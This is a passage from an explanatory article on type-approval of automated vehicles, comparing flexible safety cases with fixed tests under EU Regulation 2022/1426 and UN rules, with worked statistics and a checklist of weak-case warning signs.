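The evidence for soft requirements is the weakest of the three. A manufacturer could describe a gentle approach to the crossing and provide a few simulation reports without asking any pedestrians about it. An authority can ask for more, and it should expect a study with people outside the company to support any claim about whether the vehicle confuses pedestrians.

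For the general requirements, Op den Camp and de Gelder would estimate the remaining risk much as Zhao and colleagues do, but would also weight each crash by its severity. Engineers can compare the total with the risk from human drivers. This estimate leaves out discourtesy, which usually causes no injuries.

The French state's scenario framework separates collision avoidance, politeness between vehicles and heightened caution, and matches families of scenarios to validation tools. The distinction is useful because one drive can succeed in one respect and fail in another. If a car passes a school at 50 km/h while parked vans hide the pavement, and no child appears, it avoids a collision and inconveniences nobody, but it has not been cautious. A test of caution could measure the car's speed beside the vans without any child in the scenario. A scripted scenario is enough for this test, but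 a test of politeness usually needs someone who responds to the car.

### The tests in EU Regulation 2022/1426

Since 2022, the European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles that combine a safety case, called a "safety concept" in the regulation, with a minimum list of tests. The regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires the system to comply with local traffic rules and to anticipate what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers may do.

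Some tests are quite specific. In one, the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals a stationary pedestrian dummy in the lane. In another, a hidden dummy crosses the car's path at 5 km/h in a parking facility. In a third, the car enters a motorway while a row of vehicles drives alongside in the next lane. The list excludes tests whose situations lie outside the ODD.

The tests must also confirm that the vehicle does not behave unpredictably and that it shows "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour", for example when merging in dense traffic or driving near pedestrians. This provision has no numerical threshold, so the assessor must use some judgement even in an approval system with prescribed tests.

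*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains how the manufacturer and the authority share the work. The manufacturer carries out most of the tests. The authority agrees on the parameters, chooses which tests to conduct or witness, and spot-checks the rest of the evidence. It must conduct or witness some physical tests, but it decides how many. If the ODD covers several member states, the manufacturer must provide evidence of compliance with the traffic rules in each, though the authority need not test in all of them.

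Simulation cannot replace the physical tests, as is also the case under UN Regulation No. 157. If a simulation contains random behaviour, engineers must be able to rerun it exactly. For the hesitant pedestrians in sub-claim 5, this means saving the random values so that an assessor can replay a failed encounter.

The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle does not increase risk overall, and also that it does not do so in any safety-relevant type of scenario. With illustrative injury figures per billion kilometres, the second condition can change the result:

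| Scenario | Human drivers | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Following traffic | 100 | 60 |
| Pedestrian crossings | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 90 |

The car reduces injuries by a quarter overall but fails at crossings. Without the second condition, drivers and passengers would gain safety partly by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

### Test drives on public roads

Under the EU regulation, the authority has to check how the vehicle behaves in real traffic, including whether it follows traffic rules. Real pedestrians do things that nobody scripted, such as waving the car on or stepping off the kerb while looking at a phone. An assessor can also notice the car's habits, such as braking at every parked van, during the long stretches of a drive when nothing dangerous happens.

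The assessor needs written criteria and should record every relevant encounter, including those the car handles well. At a crossing, the record might include when the car began to slow, where it stopped, what the pedestrian did and whether the assessor found the car's behaviour acceptable. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a study by Tejada and colleagues in which expert assessors rated human drivers during test drives. The aim is to use such ratings to set acceptable ranges for measured behaviour. So far, the researchers have demonstrated this only for keeping distance on motorways.

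Two assessors may agree mainly because most driving is unremarkable. Suppose each of them accepts the car's behaviour in 90% of encounters, and they give the same verdict in 90%. If they had judged independently at random, they would already have agreed in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much better they did than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

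A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the value is 0.44, the assessors should compare their reasons before either decides on an approval.

Road drives are hard to repeat because nobody controls the traffic. If a route contains one hesitant pedestrian per drive on average, and the encounters are independent, a single drive has a 37% chance of containing none and a 26% chance of containing two or more. One car may therefore pass without meeting the situation that made another car fail on the same route. An assessor would need 16 drives to have a 95% chance of meeting at least ten hesitant pedestrians.

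The car's own behaviour also makes a road drive hard to repeat. A new software version that leaves the first junction two seconds later will meet different people at every later crossing. On a track, engineers can record the settings and run the test again, as the EU regulation requires. After a road drive, they can only rebuild the encounter in simulation or on a track, where the pedestrian may not react as the original one did.

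Assessors can partly solve this by setting a minimum number of encounters instead of kilometres, and continuing the drive until they reach it. They should also decide in advance which events end the drive with a failure. Otherwise, a company could blame each bad drive on unusual traffic and ask for another.

### Flexible safety cases or fixed tests?

Supporters of safety cases argue that open requirements need flexible evidence because legislators cannot write a test for every street. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the industry associations OICA and CLEPA welcomed the UN rules because they combine high safety with room for innovation. A fixed list of tests can also go out of date, and manufacturers can tune their cars to it. The track tests that failed to challenge the Waymo Driver had been written for driver assistance systems.

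Critics fear that, without fixed tests, approval depends on the manufacturer's own argument and the assessor's skill. The manufacturer chooses the benchmark, divides the claim into parts and selects the evidence, and it knows the software far better than the assessor does. Spot checks only partly correct this imbalance. Suppose 10 of 500 test reports contain a serious mistake. An assessor who checks 20 at random has a 66% chance of missing all 10, and would need to check about 130 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

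Assessors also audit the company, run their own tests and receive monitoring data later. But monitoring data come too late to prevent a bad approval, and a company whose procedures pass the audit can still produce a bad car.

China's representative told the UN working party that the national regulation would build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. A Chinese method for testing compliance with traffic rules has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, which engineers check in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*). Such a list makes it easier to compare two cars, but choosing the criteria still takes judgement, and a car could meet all of them and still confuse pedestrians in a situation that the list leaves out.

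The UN rules also have gaps. A British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It raised the question of whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, a manufacturer can propose a suitable method, or one that is just easy to pass.

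Differences between assessors matter more because countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 agreement. A manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be least demanding. The UN working party has set up a workshop where authorities and manufacturers can exchange interpretations, to make practice more uniform. It first met in October 2026.

End-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, are hard to assess with either safety cases or fixed tests. Japan has raised concerns in the UN group that their decisions are opaque and hard to reproduce. Engineers therefore cannot easily base a safety case on the system's design. Fixed tests do not require an explanation of the design, but engineers still have to infer from the tested cases how the system will behave in untested ones. That inference is doubtful, because the autopilots failed easy cases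 after passing harder ones.

For the crossing, fixed tests are better for checking that the car stops in time, because the criterion is clear and comparison between cars is useful. Courtesy needs an argued case, with some of the evidence coming from people outside the company. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a compromise called "acceptable means of compliance". The authority publishes one recognised way to meet a requirement, and a manufacturer that prefers another must show that it is equivalent. Assessors can then compare each case with the recognised method, although for soft requirements someone has to develop that method first.

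### Signs of a weak case

An assessor can look for these signs before checking any individual result:

- The main claim contains a word such as "properly" or "considerate" without a definition, or the definition changed after the tests.
- The case gives the number of passed runs but not the margins, or the number of violations but not how often the rule applied.
- A result for one claim stands in for another, for example when the absence of collisions is the only evidence that pedestrians feel safe.
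- The tests cover less than the ODD. A car that is supposed to drive in rain may have only a handful of wet runs.
- Several methods depend on the same log, driver model or dataset, and the case counts them as independent.
- The developers trained the car with the same simulated pedestrians that they later used to test it.
- The evidence comes from an earlier software version, and nobody explains why it still applies.
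- All participants in a study were employees or students.
- The case reports no failed tests and no remaining doubts. Engineers who looked hard for faults would normally have found some.
- The monitoring plan lists the data that the company will collect but not the result that would make it restrict or stop the service.

Some of these have innocent explanations. For example, a manufacturer may reasonably reuse evidence from an earlier version if the update changed only the entertainment system. The assessor should ask for the reason in writing and test it, for instance by rerunning a few of the old crossing scenarios with the new software.
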